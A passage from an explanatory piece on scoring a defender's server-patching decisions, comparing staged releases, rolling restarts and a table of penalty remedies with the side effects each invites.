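Rolling restarts can achieve nearly as much for a service with spare servers. In the earlier error-budget example, a rolling restart used about a twentieth as much of the budget as a full restart did.

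Staged release reduces the harm from a bad patch, and it can fit within a three-day deadline. Suppose a company patches 1% of its servers immediately, 10% by the end of the first day, 50% by the end of the second and all of them by the end of the third. The average server stays exposed for about 2.4 days, only slightly less than if the company patched everything on the third day, but the company has three days to notice faults. If attackers are already active, it may need to shorten the stages to hours.

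### How the remedies compare

The table applies each remedy separately to the worked example, where the defender's threshold starts at 1.4% and the owner's is 0.14%.

| Remedy | What it changes | Defender's threshold | New failure it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the breach penalty to 100 | $L$ | 0.7% | Unrecorded breaches, and needless shutdowns if the penalty is too high |
| Run a known attack every period | Makes a scored breach certain | Patches every known flaw | Needless patching, and fixes that block only the test attack |
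| Charge 0.62 points per period of exposure | Subtracts $e/L$ | 0.14% | Needless patching if the charge is slightly too high, and less searching for flaws |
| Exempt the restart | Removes $dv$ | 1% | Constant restarts, and outages disguised as maintenance |
| Cap the disruption penalty at 20% | Limits $dv + (N-d)sv$ | 1.4% | Blocking of legitimate use across the network |
| Limit lost service to 10% | Replaces the penalty with a limit | Patches every known flaw | Needless patching within the limit, and neglect beyond it |
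| Switch priorities after an attack | Favours chosen servers | 1.4% until the attack | Neglect of other machines |
| Patch live | Sets $d$ to zero | 1%, and 0.1% for the owner | Faster spread of bad patches |

Of the remedies in the table, only the exposure charge matches the owner's threshold, and that is because its size was chosen to match it. Raising the breach penalty to 500 would also match the threshold if the scorer detected every breach.

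Scorers who combine remedies have to recalculate the penalties. If they exempted the restart and also deducted 0.62 points per period of exposure, patching would lose 49 points while leaving the flaw open would lose 62, even with no chance of an attack. The defender would then patch every known flaw, and customers would get slower service for protection they didn't need.
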